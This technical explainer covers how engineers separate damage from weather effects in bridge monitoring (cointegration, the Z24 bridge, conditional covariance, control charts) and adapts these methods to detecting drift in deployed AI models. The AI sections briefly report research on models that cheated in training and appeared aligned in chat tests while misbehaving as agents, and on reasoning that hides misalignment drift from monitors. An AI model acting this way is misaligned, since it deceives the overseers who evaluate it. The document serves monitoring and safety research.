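Here yₜ is the list of features at time t, Δyₜ is the change since the previous reading, and eₜ is noise. The matrix Π describes the long-run relations between the features. If y₁ − 2y₂ is above its usual value, for example, the term Πyₜ₋₁ pulls the next readings back towards it. The B matrices describe short-run adjustments, which matter less for monitoring. In practice, the engineer does the following:

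1. Check that each feature is non-stationary but that its changes from one reading to the next are stationary.
2. Run the procedure on healthy readings from a wide range of conditions.
3. Take the combination that it ranks as most stationary.
4. Set limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the combination's average in the training data.
5. Treat a lasting departure from those limits as a sign of damage.

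Cointegration and minor components can both be used to find a combination of features that hardly changes on a healthy structure. Minor components are the smallest principal components, so they are found last. Each must be at right angles to all the earlier components, which may rule out the best combination. The Johansen procedure, used in cointegration, finds the most stationary combination first, which is why Cross and colleagues think it may prove more useful.

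Cointegration also assumes linear relations. It can cancel several conditions at once only if there are more features than independent trends. Its theory describes series that can wander indefinitely, as prices can, whereas temperature returns to similar values every year. Engineers use it as an approximation, so its value depends on how well it works on real structures.

### Three methods on a drilled plate

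Cross and colleagues used the carbon-fibre plate described in the last section to compare three methods that don't require temperature measurements. They recorded 2,944 ultrasonic signals: 1,355 at a steady 25°C, 1,127 while the temperature cycled, and 462 after they had drilled the 10 mm hole. An ordinary novelty detector had flagged many of the signals from the undamaged plate. They tested whether normalization could remove these false alarms while keeping the hole detectable.

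The first method was to look for individual features that temperature hardly affected. Six of the 50 signal strengths qualified. A detector using only those six accepted almost all the healthy readings and flagged every reading from the drilled plate. But most of the six were far from the strongest part of the signal. Damage is also likely to affect such features less, so the detector might have missed a smaller hole.

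The minor-component method discarded 40 of the 50 components. The remaining ten accounted for only 0.005% of the variation, yet the detector accepted all the healthy readings from the temperature cycles and clearly flagged all the damaged ones. This result slightly overstates the detector's performance, because half of those healthy readings were used to calculate the components. In a second test, with components calculated from only the first 2,000 readings, the detector also clearly detected the hole.

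The outcome depended on how Cross and colleagues scaled the features. Analysts commonly rescale features to equal variance before calculating principal components, but Cross and colleagues had not. When they did, some of the temperature pattern returned and healthy readings crossed the limit several times. Without rescaling, the minor components consist mainly of weak signals that temperature barely affects. Using these components reduces false alarms, but they may also respond less to damage.

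Cointegration gave most weight to the strong part of the signal. The combination of all 50 features stayed within its limits while the plate was healthy, except for a brief spike when the temperature cycles began. It moved far outside them after the drilling. The spike disappeared when Cross and colleagues used only 20 features or the second-ranked combination. The most stationary combination is therefore not always the best for monitoring.

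All three methods separated the damaged plate from the healthy one, so the experiment does not show which would detect the smallest damage. The test was also easy, because temperature was the only condition that varied and the hole was directly between the transmitter and the receiver. For real structures, where data from damaged states are scarce, Cross and colleagues suggest altering healthy data to imitate damage and checking whether the monitor detects it.

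### Frost on the Z24 bridge

The Z24 bridge in Switzerland became a standard test for normalization because its data cover both a long healthy period and real damage. It was a concrete highway bridge from 1963 with a 30 m main span. According to *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, it had no known structural problems, but a new railway beside the road required a bridge with a longer side span. Researchers monitored the Z24 for almost a year, then carried out fifteen progressive damage tests before it was demolished at the end of 1998.

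Peeters and De Roeck (2001) used data from the undamaged structure to fit regression models of how each natural frequency varied with temperature. They treated a frequency outside the model's confidence interval as a sign that something other than temperature had probably changed it. The first frequency varied roughly linearly with temperature above 0°C but behaved differently below it, probably because ice stiffened parts of the structure or the ground around its supports.

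Frost also changed the relations between the frequencies, which is a problem for cointegration. The second frequency followed one line against the other three in warm weather and a different line in cold weather. In the two-frequency example, suppose that below 0°C, y₁ becomes 10 − 0.06T while y₂ keeps its old equation. The combination y₁ − 2y₂ is then −0.04T, which is 0.20 at −5°C. The damage considered earlier moved it by only 0.10, so limits wide enough to avoid false alarms in frost would miss that damage.

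Shi and colleagues found much the same on the real bridge, where ordinary cointegration of the first four frequencies gave a largely stationary combination that hardly showed the damage. *On Engle-Granger Cointegration Using Treed Gaussian Processes* (Worden and Cross, 2023) explains that the Johansen procedure is provably optimal when a linear combination can remove the shared trends, but fails when the trends follow a curved path through the features.

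The remedy is to use one combination in the cold and another in the warm. In the example, y₁ − 6y₂ is constant at −20 below freezing, so the monitor could switch to it whenever the temperature falls below zero. Shi and colleagues find the switching temperature from the data:

1. Sort the healthy readings by temperature.
2. Split them at a trial breakpoint.
3. Use the Johansen procedure to find a combination for each part.
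4. Join the two resulting series and calculate a test statistic that measures how stationary the joined series is.
5. Repeat for every breakpoint between the coldest 15% and the warmest 15% of the readings, and keep the one with the most stationary result.
6. For each new reading, use the combination that belongs to its temperature.

They first tried this on a simulated chain of four masses and five springs, in which the springs' response to temperature changed at 0°C. The procedure estimated the breakpoint at 0.48°C. The two combinations clearly showed a 20% loss of stiffness in one spring, which ordinary cointegration had barely detected.

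On the Z24 bridge, the procedure selected a single breakpoint at 0.98°C. The combined series stayed mostly within its limits while the bridge was healthy and shifted sharply as soon as the damage began. With two breakpoints, at 2.36°C and 3.95°C, the healthy series was even steadier. The regime between them is only 1.6°C wide, which is hard to explain by freezing alone. However, an earlier model of a different type switched at about the same temperatures.

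The comparison with ordinary cointegration may be a little unfair. Shi and colleagues trained both methods on every second reading, and Cross and colleagues had earlier reported that the Johansen procedure chooses worse combinations when the training readings are not consecutive. Sorting by temperature disrupts the order further. Shi and colleagues accept that this destroys the short-run adjustments in the equation. But they argue that the long-run relation survives because it holds at each moment separately, and the clear response to damage supports their argument.

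A more practical concern is that the training data came from the colder seasons. The combined series drifted upwards in the warmer months before any damage, and Shi and colleagues suspect that hot weather may be another regime, but they could not check this with only ten months of data. The switching method also needs temperature measurements, so it loses the main advantage of cointegration.

Jian, Stoura and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Damage from Operational Variability*, try to handle complicated conditions without measuring them. They train a neural network to compress each stretch of vibration into two short lists of numbers, one intended to describe damage and the other to describe everything else. The network has to reconstruct the vibration from both lists together, and its spectrum from the damage list alone. The training also uses a baseline period in which the weather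 and traffic vary but the damage is assumed to stay the same. It penalizes any difference between the damage lists from two moments in that period, since such a difference can only come from the conditions.

Jian and colleagues report good results on a bridge and a gearbox. The structure does not have to be intact during the baseline period, as long as its condition does not change. But damage that affects vibration in the same way as the weather is probably still a problem. A network that has learned to filter out a change caused by warm days is likely to filter out the same change when a crack causes it.

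### When conditions change the spread

Each method so far is designed to keep the normalized feature's average constant. Weather can also change how widely the healthy readings scatter around that average. In Shi and colleagues' 2019 study of the National Physical Laboratory's bridge in England, a cointegrated combination of readings from eight tilt sensors varied much more at some times of year than at others.

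A fixed alarm limit works badly on such data. Suppose the readings have a standard deviation of 1 in mild weather and 3 in frost. Limits of ±3 cause few false alarms in mild weather, but in frost about 32% of healthy readings fall outside them, because the limits are only one standard deviation from the mean. Widening the limits to ±9 prevents most of these false alarms, but in mild weather damage would then have to shift a reading by about nine standard deviations to raise an alarm.

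Averaging each day's 24 hourly readings helped on the tilt sensors, and damage eventually pushed the average past its limits. Shi and colleagues propose a more thorough remedy. They split each signal into a slow trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder, then apply cointegration to the slow trends. This removes the changing daily swings, but it would presumably also discard any evidence of damage that appeared only in those swings.

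If the conditions are measured, the engineer can let the expected spread vary with them. This is the idea behind the conditional covariance. The distance from the baseline becomes

D(z) = (x − m(z))ᵀ S(z)⁻¹ (x − m(z))

where x is the list of features, z stands for the measured conditions, and m(z) and S(z) are the average and covariance expected under those conditions. This is the Mahalanobis squared distance with a baseline that changes with the weather. For a single feature with the standard deviations above, a reading 4 units from its expected value scores 16 in mild weather and only 1.8 in frost.

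One way to estimate S(z) is to take each healthy reading, subtract the average expected at its temperature, and multiply the remainders for each pair of features. The covariance at, say, 5°C is then a weighted average of those products, with the most weight on readings taken close to 5°C. Unlike separate baselines for each temperature band, this estimate doesn't jump at the band boundaries, and it can use readings from nearby temperatures where data are sparse.

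Neumann and colleagues tested the method on a 50 m concrete bridge over a motorway in Hamburg. They used hourly readings from six strain sensors and one temperature sensor, and trained on data from July 2023 to February 2024. To simulate damage, they placed sandbags on the middle of the bridge, first 680 kg, then 1,420 kg and then 2,160 kg, for ten days each. They compared three kinds of normalization: discarding the largest principal component, regressing on temperature, and applying the conditional method.

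The first two methods never raised an alarm while the sand was on the bridge, even at full load. The conditional method raised an alarm for 64% to 100% of the readings, depending on how heavily the monitor smoothed the data over time. Regression had removed the effect of temperature on the average strain, but the sensors' variances and the correlations between them still changed with temperature. Discarding the largest component barely changed the correlations.

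The difference in detection is large, but it comes from a single bridge and from added weight rather than lost stiffness. The conditional method's advantage in false alarms depends on the smoothing. Without smoothing, it gave 21 false alarms, against 85 for the component method and 92 for regression. With the heaviest smoothing, the setting at which it detected the sand all the time, it gave 12, against 7 for the component method and 9 for regression. The false alarms that Neumann and colleagues describe occurred in October and December, within the training period, so the rates could be higher in unfamiliar weather.

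That paper allowed for only one condition. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) extends the method to several conditions and compares five ways of estimating the averages and covariances. One test used eight natural frequencies of a steel railway bridge near Leuven, Belgium. These frequencies vary much more in cold weather, and standard methods had given clusters of false alarms on cold days. The conditional distance removed most of these false alarms and still detected the change when engineers later refitted the bridge, although one of the five estimators did so much less reliably.

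When several conditions affect a measurement, the engineer has to decide how complex a model of their effects to use. On the Hamburg bridge, Neumann and colleagues used two temperatures and the humidity. A simple model added up the separate effects of the three. A more flexible one also let the effect of each depend on the others, so that humidity could matter more on a cold day than on a warm one. The flexible model gave 65 false alarms before the sand arrived, compared with 13 for the simple one, and detected the sand less often.

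A likely reason is that February had combinations of temperature and humidity that were rare or absent in the training months. The flexible model had to estimate what was normal for those combinations from little or no data, while the simple model could use separate estimates of the effects of temperature and humidity. A baseline that covers the full range of each condition can still lack some combinations, such as days that are both very cold and very dry, and a flexible model is most likely to fail on those.

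## Removing the effects of prompts, users and serving changes from AI measurements

A model's average score can change because people ask it different questions, much as a bridge's natural frequency can change because the weather is different. Suppose a developer scores each answer from 0 to 1 for a trait such as sycophancy. Answers to coding prompts average 0.10 and answers to medical prompts average 0.30. If 80% of the prompts are about coding and 20% about medicine, the overall average is

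0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14

When the mix moves to 50/50, the overall average rises to 0.20, although the model has not changed at all.

The developer can correct for this by comparing coding answers only with earlier coding answers, and medical answers only with earlier medical ones. Both averages are unchanged, so the model has not drifted. The same comparison can reveal damage that doesn't change the overall average. If the medical average rises from 0.30 to 0.50 while the share of medical prompts falls from 20% to 10%, the overall average stays at 0.14.

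In symbols, if x is the prompt and y is the answer, then

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x)

A change in p(x) means users are asking different things, and a change in p(y | x) means the model is answering the same things differently. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a separate statistical test for each kind of change and warn that an average can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients. They discuss models that predict clinical outcomes and exclude language models. In their paper, y is the patient's actual outcome, so applying p(y | x) to a model's answers is an adaptation.

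Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. The six riskiest subject areas also became more common, but the rate rose within those areas too, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

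That still does not show that the model had changed. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Or, as the model made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left feedback about them, which would make the risky conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Comparing within topics only removes differences that the topic labels capture.

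### Fixed test prompts and live traffic

Engineers can measure a bridge's vibration by shaking it with a known force, as they did on the I-40 bridge, or by recording its response to wind and traffic, which they don't control. Testing an AI system with a fixed set of prompts is like the first method, and measuring its responses to live user requests is like the second.

Fixed prompts hold p(x) constant, but they can't be used to measure drift on subjects they leave out, and short ones miss behavior that develops over a long conversation. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found that the most test-like prompts in the fine-tuning study showed no less drift than the others, but could not rule the problem out. Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat during training. After further safety training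 on chat-style prompts, the model looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Live traffic covers actual use, but prompts, users and servers all vary at once. The mix of topics can change along with the model. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely to be about programming than those with GPT-3.5, and 33% more likely to be about health. The users change as well. In data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that population-wide trends reflected differences between people who had started at different times, not changes in how each person used Copilot. A developer should therefore record when each user started.

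A developer who has kept the accepted version can combine the two designs by replaying a sample of recent live prompts through both that version and the current one. Both versions then receive the same real prompts, so changes in the mix of prompts don't affect the comparison. This approach is an inference from the engineering. Users have to allow their prompts to be replayed, and the method works best for the first message of a conversation, since later messages respond to answers that only one version gave.

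### Conditions to record

A record of the conditions behind each answer serves the same purpose as a thermometer reading in structural monitoring. It includes the prompt's topic, language and length, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the hardware, the numerical precision, and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver versions and library updates, which can also change the numbers a model computes.

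It makes sense to record how much reasoning the settings allow, as well as whether reasoning is on, because Kaplan found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the drift in one fine-tuned model's answers. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much drift as real reasoning did. It also makes sense to record the answer format. Kaplan cites work by Dickson (2025) in which models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers twice as often when the prompt asked for structured data.

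### How much serving changes alone can do

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with fixed weights and randomness set to its minimum, as happens with border inputs. The underlying cause is rounding during addition, which can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). These small differences can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

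*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The paper argues that the main cause of the variation is the number of requests the server processes together, which changes with demand and alters the order in which numbers are added. The usual explanation is that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order. When the researchers made the calculation independent of the number of requests processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

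The effect of hardware and batch size on accuracy depends on the model and the test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with randomness set to its minimum. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that did not reason at length varied by less than 2 points on either test. A developer who tests a reasoning model on a few dozen hard problems should therefore use the same hardware each time,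 or expect apparent drift.

Removing this variation slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. A developer could accept that slowdown for test prompts alone, but the test prompts would then run on different software from users' requests, and the developer could miss the kind of serving bug that affected Claude in 2025.

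Server demand follows a daily and weekly pattern, so the quality of a model's answers might too. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but they attribute about 20% of the variance in the average score to daily and weekly rhythms, which together shifted the score by up to 14% of the scale.

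The evidence for these rhythms is weaker than it looks, because the analysis tested about 88 frequencies separately at the 5% level. Around four should have passed by chance, and six did. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to cheaper versions of a model at busy times, but they did not test this. They also studied only one question on one model. Still, their advice to spread measurements evenly over a full week is easy to follow and would protect a baseline if the rhythms are real.

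Serving changes made deliberately to save resources can have larger effects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had an AI judge rate answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Storing a Qwen model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 changed its scores on English and Chinese prose by at most 0.3 points. At 3 bits, its scores fell by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics, but only 0.1 on simple arithmetic. The same 3-bit method lowered a Llama model's overall score by 1.8 points and the Qwen model's by 0.7.

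Early exit, another way to save compute, skips some of the model's layers. One version lowered scores by 0.7 points on English prose and 2.5 points on multi-step mathematics, where the number of problems solved fell from 19 of 27 to 6. A developer who tested it only on prose would greatly underestimate the loss on mathematics.

### Stratification and regression

Stratification means comparing measurements taken under similar conditions, as engineers do when they keep a separate baseline for each temperature band on a bridge. The method applies directly to AI wherever developers log the conditions, and Sharma and colleagues have demonstrated it on live data. In both fields, splitting the data into many groups can leave too little in each. For example, ten topics, five languages, three prompt lengths, two reasoning settings and three kinds of hardware make 900 combinations, so 100,000 scored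 answers give an average of 111 per combination. If 1% of answers are harmful, that is about one harmful answer per combination, far too few to detect a moderate change.

Regression, which monitors the difference between actual and predicted scores, needs less data. The developer could fit an equation such as this to answers from the accepted version:

score = a + (effect of topic) + (effect of language) + b × (prompt length)

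This equation assumes that the effects are additive. They were not in Kaplan's 3-bit results, where the loss on multi-step mathematics was twice the loss on English prose, so no single correction for precision would suit both. The equation would need a separate effect of precision for each topic, and each added effect requires more data.

Damage to a bridge does not change the weather, but some of the conditions that developers might log for an AI system are partly results of the model's behaviour. For example, GPT-4's answers to the prime-number questions became much shorter when it stopped reasoning step by step, so a regression that corrected for answer length could have hidden much of the drop in accuracy. Prompt length is safer to include because the user sets it. For the same reason, developers should take the topic from the user's first message, before the model can influence the conversation.

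If a developer subtracts the average effect of each kind of hardware and keeps re-estimating that effect from new data, the correction will hide a bug that affects one kind of chip. The developer should instead estimate these effects once, while the system is healthy, and then hold them fixed. For a planned change such as a switch to 3-bit weights, the developer should remove the effect when checking whether fine-tuning harmed the model, but leave it in when checking whether users now get worse answers.

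### Why projection is risky

Projection removes the directions in which a healthy bridge's readings vary most, and it needs no log of conditions. To apply it to activations, a developer could fine-tune a model on several harmless datasets, find the direction in which its activations usually move, and ignore all movement along it. However, this could miss harmful fine-tuning, which may move the activations in the same direction.

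Nghiem and colleagues measured how closely each fine-tuned model's movement followed the main axis of drift, which runs towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In two of the four models they studied, Llama and Gemma, the cosine was about 0.98 for nearly every dataset, whether or not the resulting model was misaligned. Training these two models on ordinary school mathematics moved them in practically the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far.

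If a movement has a cosine of 0.98 to the axis, removing the axis leaves only √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 20% of the movement's length. The removed part is also useful for detection, since a monitor that used only distance along the axis caught 81% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones.

Nghiem and colleagues did not set out to test projection, so the conclusion that it could remove the signal is an inference from this geometry. However, the seven traits could still distinguish the two Llama models that had moved equally far along the axis, so the remaining 20% may contain enough information for a monitor. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless and harmful training differed more in direction, so projection would probably remove less of the signal.

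The objection applies to removing the effect of harmless updates. Removing differences between topics or servers may be safer, and Klein's work on restaurant reviews is a small success of this kind. Before relying on this, a developer would have to check that the alarm still detects models that were deliberately harmed.

### What cointegration would require

Cointegration, which looks for a combination of wandering signals that stays steady, would suit a developer who cannot log topics, perhaps for privacy reasons. If u is the share of medical prompts in the opening example, the average score is 0.10 + 0.20u. If a second trait averages 0.05 + 0.10u, both averages rise as medical prompts become more common, but the first minus twice the second stays at zero for any u. If the model's medical score on the first trait then rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the combination becomes 0.05u, or 0.025 when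 half the prompts are medical. The developer does not need to know u to see this change.

To use cointegration, the developer would need to record several signals at the same times over a long healthy period. The signals would have to outnumber the independent causes of drift, and the relations between signals would have to stay linear. Live traffic might supply such signals. Fixed prompts sent to fixed weights probably would not, because cointegration is for signals that wander, and Tschisgale and Wulff's scores showed no lasting trend. A greater difficulty is that engineers had almost a year of healthy data from the unchanged Z24 bridge, whereas AI developers often release new versions within months, and each release can change the relations between signals.

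It is unclear whether anyone has tried cointegration on AI signals. Its most promising use is probably detecting serving faults between releases, when the model's weights are supposed to stay the same.

### Matched controls

A developer who makes a change deliberately can avoid much of this statistical correction by making the same change twice, once with harmless content. An engineer would need two identical bridges in the same weather, but a developer only needs a second copy of the model. For fine-tuning, the steps are:

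1. Start two copies from the same accepted version.
2. Fine-tune one on the real dataset.
3. Fine-tune the other on harmless answers to the same prompts, with the same number of examples and the same settings.
4. Put the same test prompts to both copies on the same servers, and compare the results.

Suppose a trait score is 0.14 in the accepted version, 0.19 in the copy fine-tuned on harmless answers and 0.26 in the one fine-tuned on the real answers. The total drift is 0.12, of which 0.05 comes from fine-tuning itself and 0.07 from the content of the answers.

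Nghiem and colleagues built their extreme-sports pairs by having GPT-4o write a harmless answer to replace each dangerous one. In two models, training on the harmless answers alone caused well over half as much drift as training on the dangerous ones. Kaplan likewise compared models trained on harmful advice with models trained on correct advice. In an experiment Kaplan describes, Betley and colleagues kept even the answers the same. Training on insecure code made a model broadly misaligned, but training on the same code had little effect when the prompt gave it an educational purpose.

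Serving changes can have matched controls too. Kaplan used speculative decoding as a control, in which a model that needs less compute proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects them. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same probabilities as the full model's, apart from rounding, so any loss of quality points to a software fault. The control exposed two such faults during development. In the final tests, it differed from the unmodified Qwen model by 0.05 points, well within the noise. On Llama, it scored 0.14 points lower than the unmodified model, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero, so a control that should show no difference may still show a small one.

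Matched controls are the strongest of these designs, but only the person making the change can use them. They require roughly twice as much training, and somebody has to write or find a harmless version of the training data, which is easy in an experiment where the researcher knows which answers are harmful. A company worried about unknown harm in its own data would have to use a trusted dataset on the same subject, so some of the measured difference would come from the change of dataset.

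### A monitor for automated vehicles

*Meets Expectations* (Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, 2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, describes the closest existing adaptation of this engineering approach to AI, a health monitor for a neural network that detects pedestrians in images from a vehicle's camera. The network finds fewer pedestrians when the lens is faulty because scratches reduce the contrast of the image. It also finds fewer in heavy rain or fog, even when nothing is wrong with the camera. If the lens deteriorates just as the weather improves with the season, the detection rate may hardly change, hiding the damage.

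Their monitor is a Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. It includes the weather, the condition of the lens, the contrast and noise in the image, the detection network's robustness to them, and the detection rate. When the detection rate is low, the monitor infers the probable causes.

A small example with invented numbers shows how it allows for the weather. Suppose 5% of lenses have bad scratches. In clear weather, a low detection rate occurs 40% of the time with a scratched lens and 2% of the time with a good one. After a low reading, the probability of scratches is

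(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 51%

Suppose that in fog, a low rate occurs 80% of the time with a scratched lens and 50% of the time with a good one. The same reading now gives only an 8% probability that the lens is scratched, because fog alone can explain the low rate.

The monitor also tries to separate faults in the AI from faults in the equipment around it. If both detection and image quality are poor, the likely cause is the lens or the signal processing. Poor detection despite a good enough image suggests a fault in the neural network. In one worked example, Borth and colleagues expected a contrast of 25 out of 100 to always be sufficient, but the observed detection rate implied a 60% chance that it was not.

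A car on the road has no count of the pedestrians it missed, so its monitor uses later detections to find earlier misses. If the camera first detects someone at 10 metres when it should have detected them at 20 metres in that weather, it is performing worse than it should. A coding assistant could have a similar check, since code it wrote early in a session may fail a test later.

Borth and colleagues calibrated the monitor with simulated and existing driving data and illustrated it with worked examples, but they did not report how often it raises false alarms or misses real faults. Adapting the design to a language model would also be harder, because physics explains why fog reduces a camera's contrast, whereas a developer would have to estimate from data how each topic or serving condition affects a model's answers.

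## Setting alarm thresholds and controlling false alarms

Normalization never removes all harmless variation in a feature, so engineers have to decide how unusual a reading must be before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose healthy readings have an average of 0, damage raises the average to 3, and readings in both conditions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the monitor misses 6.7% of damaged cases and flags 6.7% of healthy ones. Raising the threshold to 2.26 cuts the false alarm rate to 1.2% but increases the share of damaged cases missed to 23%.

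The best compromise depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability of damage given the reading, C_M is the cost of a miss and C_F is the cost of a false alarm, then raising an alarm is cheaper on average when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of damage exceeds about 1%. In the example, if 1 case in 100 involves damage, this rule sets the threshold at 1.5. If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 2.26.

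The cost of a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Rerunning a few hundred test prompts costs an AI developer very little, but withdrawing a model from millions of users costs a lot. A low threshold therefore makes sense for retesting, and a much higher one for withdrawal.

### How many alarms are real

The probability of damage after an alarm depends heavily on how common damage was in the first place. Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor detected 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged about 2% of safe ones. Applied to 10,000 checkpoints, those rates give the following results:

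| | 1 in 100 dangerous | 1 in 1,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous checkpoints | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 98 | 10 |
| False alarms | 198 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 33% | 5% |

With a false positive rate of about 0.1%, half of the alarms would be real even if only 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous. Nobody knows how common dangerous checkpoints are in ordinary development. Researchers deliberately create many of them for experiments, so the share of alarms that are real is usually much higher in an experiment than a developer should expect.

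The problem is worse for probes that check individual answers. Published false positive rates for activation probes come mainly from prepared test sets rather than live traffic. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones. If a service produces a million answers a day, 100 of them harmful, the probe flags about 1,000 harmless answers and 90 harmful ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

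Such a probe would be a poor basis for blocking answers, but it could still reveal drift. If the number of harmful answers doubles to 200, the daily total of flags rises from about 1,090 to 1,180. That increase of 90 is 2.7 times the usual random variation. A developer could confirm the rise within a few days if the probe's false positive rate stays the same, but a new mix of prompts can easily change that rate.

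### Many tests, many false alarms

One channel tested daily at the 1% level gives 3 or 4 false alarms a year. With 50 independent channels, the chance that none raises a false alarm on a given day is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so at least one does on 39% of days. Real channels are often correlated. If they tend to raise false alarms together, the alarms fall on fewer days, but there are still about 180 a year.

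The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable number of false alarms among the tests. If 50 channels are tested daily and one false alarm a year is acceptable, each test can have a false positive rate of 1 in 18,250. For normally distributed readings, that raises the threshold from 2.33 standard deviations above the average to 3.87, which makes small damage harder to detect. Combining the channels into a single distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, leaves only one test a day, but may make a small change in one channel harder to notice.

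### Modelling the largest healthy readings

A limit that healthy readings exceed once in 18,250 tests is far out in the tail of the distribution, where engineers have few readings or none. The Monte Carlo limit described earlier assumes a normal distribution, and that assumption is least reliable in the tail. Extreme-value methods model the largest healthy readings directly:

1. Divide a long healthy record into blocks, such as days, and keep the largest reading from each.
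2. Fit the generalized extreme value distribution to these maxima: G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}. Here G(x) is the probability that a block's largest reading stays below x, μ sets the typical size of the maxima, σ sets their spread, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and solve for x.

The maxima of large blocks tend towards the generalized extreme value distribution for most common kinds of data, much as averages tend towards a normal distribution. Suppose the daily maxima have location μ = 10 and scale σ = 1, and the owner accepts one false alarm a year. The alarm limit is then 15.9 if the shape parameter ξ is close to 0, but 21.3 if ξ is 0.2. A few weeks of data are probably too few to distinguish between these values of ξ, so a one-year limit based on a short record is only a rough estimate. Most AI developers have short records because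 they release new versions frequently.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies a simpler version of the idea to four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness. For each classifier, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest value of the test statistic in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima. About 3% of harmless streams should then have caused an alarm, but the measured rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%. With only 50 maxima, the 97th percentile depends on the largest two or three, which may explain some of the spread, although Leong did not test this. Fitting an extreme-value distribution would use all 50 maxima, but no one has yet tried this on these classifiers.

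### Control charts that accumulate small deviations

A threshold on single readings ignores the order in which they arrive. Ten consecutive readings one standard deviation above average are strong evidence of a change, although none is unusual alone. For decades, factories have used control charts to detect such runs. In the formulas below, xₜ is the reading at time t, measured in standard deviations from the baseline average.

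The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent readings the most weight:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

The chart raises an alarm when zₜ is more than L√(λ/(2 − λ)) from zero. A small λ gives more weight to past observations, which helps the chart detect small, lasting changes.

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the amounts by which readings exceed an allowance k:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

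A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running sum, Sₜ, exceeds a limit h. On a healthy system, most readings are below k, the amount subtracted from each reading, so the sum keeps returning to zero. If k = 0.5 and damage raises the average reading to 1, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading and reaches h = 5 after about ten. A second sum, with the signs of the readings reversed, detects decreases.

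The figure to specify for such a chart is its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when the system is healthy and short after damage. For independent, normally distributed readings, typical settings give these averages:

| Chart | Healthy | After a shift of 1 standard deviation | After a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single readings, limits at ±3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
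| EWMA, λ = 0.1, L = 2.814 | 500 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5, both directions | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

The EWMA and CUSUM charts detect the small shift about four times sooner than a chart of single readings, with fewer false alarms. The single-reading chart works slightly better for large, sudden shifts, so it can make sense to run both kinds.

An average run length is easier to interpret than an error rate per test, because the owner can convert it into time. An average run length of 370 readings on a healthy system means about one false alarm a year with daily readings, but one every fifteen days with hourly readings. Because this is an average, a false alarm can come much sooner, and with limits at ±3 there is a 10% chance of one within the first 39 readings.

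Charts that accumulate small deviations also accumulate small errors in the baseline. If the true healthy average is 0.25 standard deviations from the estimate, the CUSUM chart's healthy run length falls from 465 readings to 139. Readings taken close together often share the same weather or server load, which usually shortens the run length further. These charts therefore need better normalization and a longer baseline than a threshold on single readings does.

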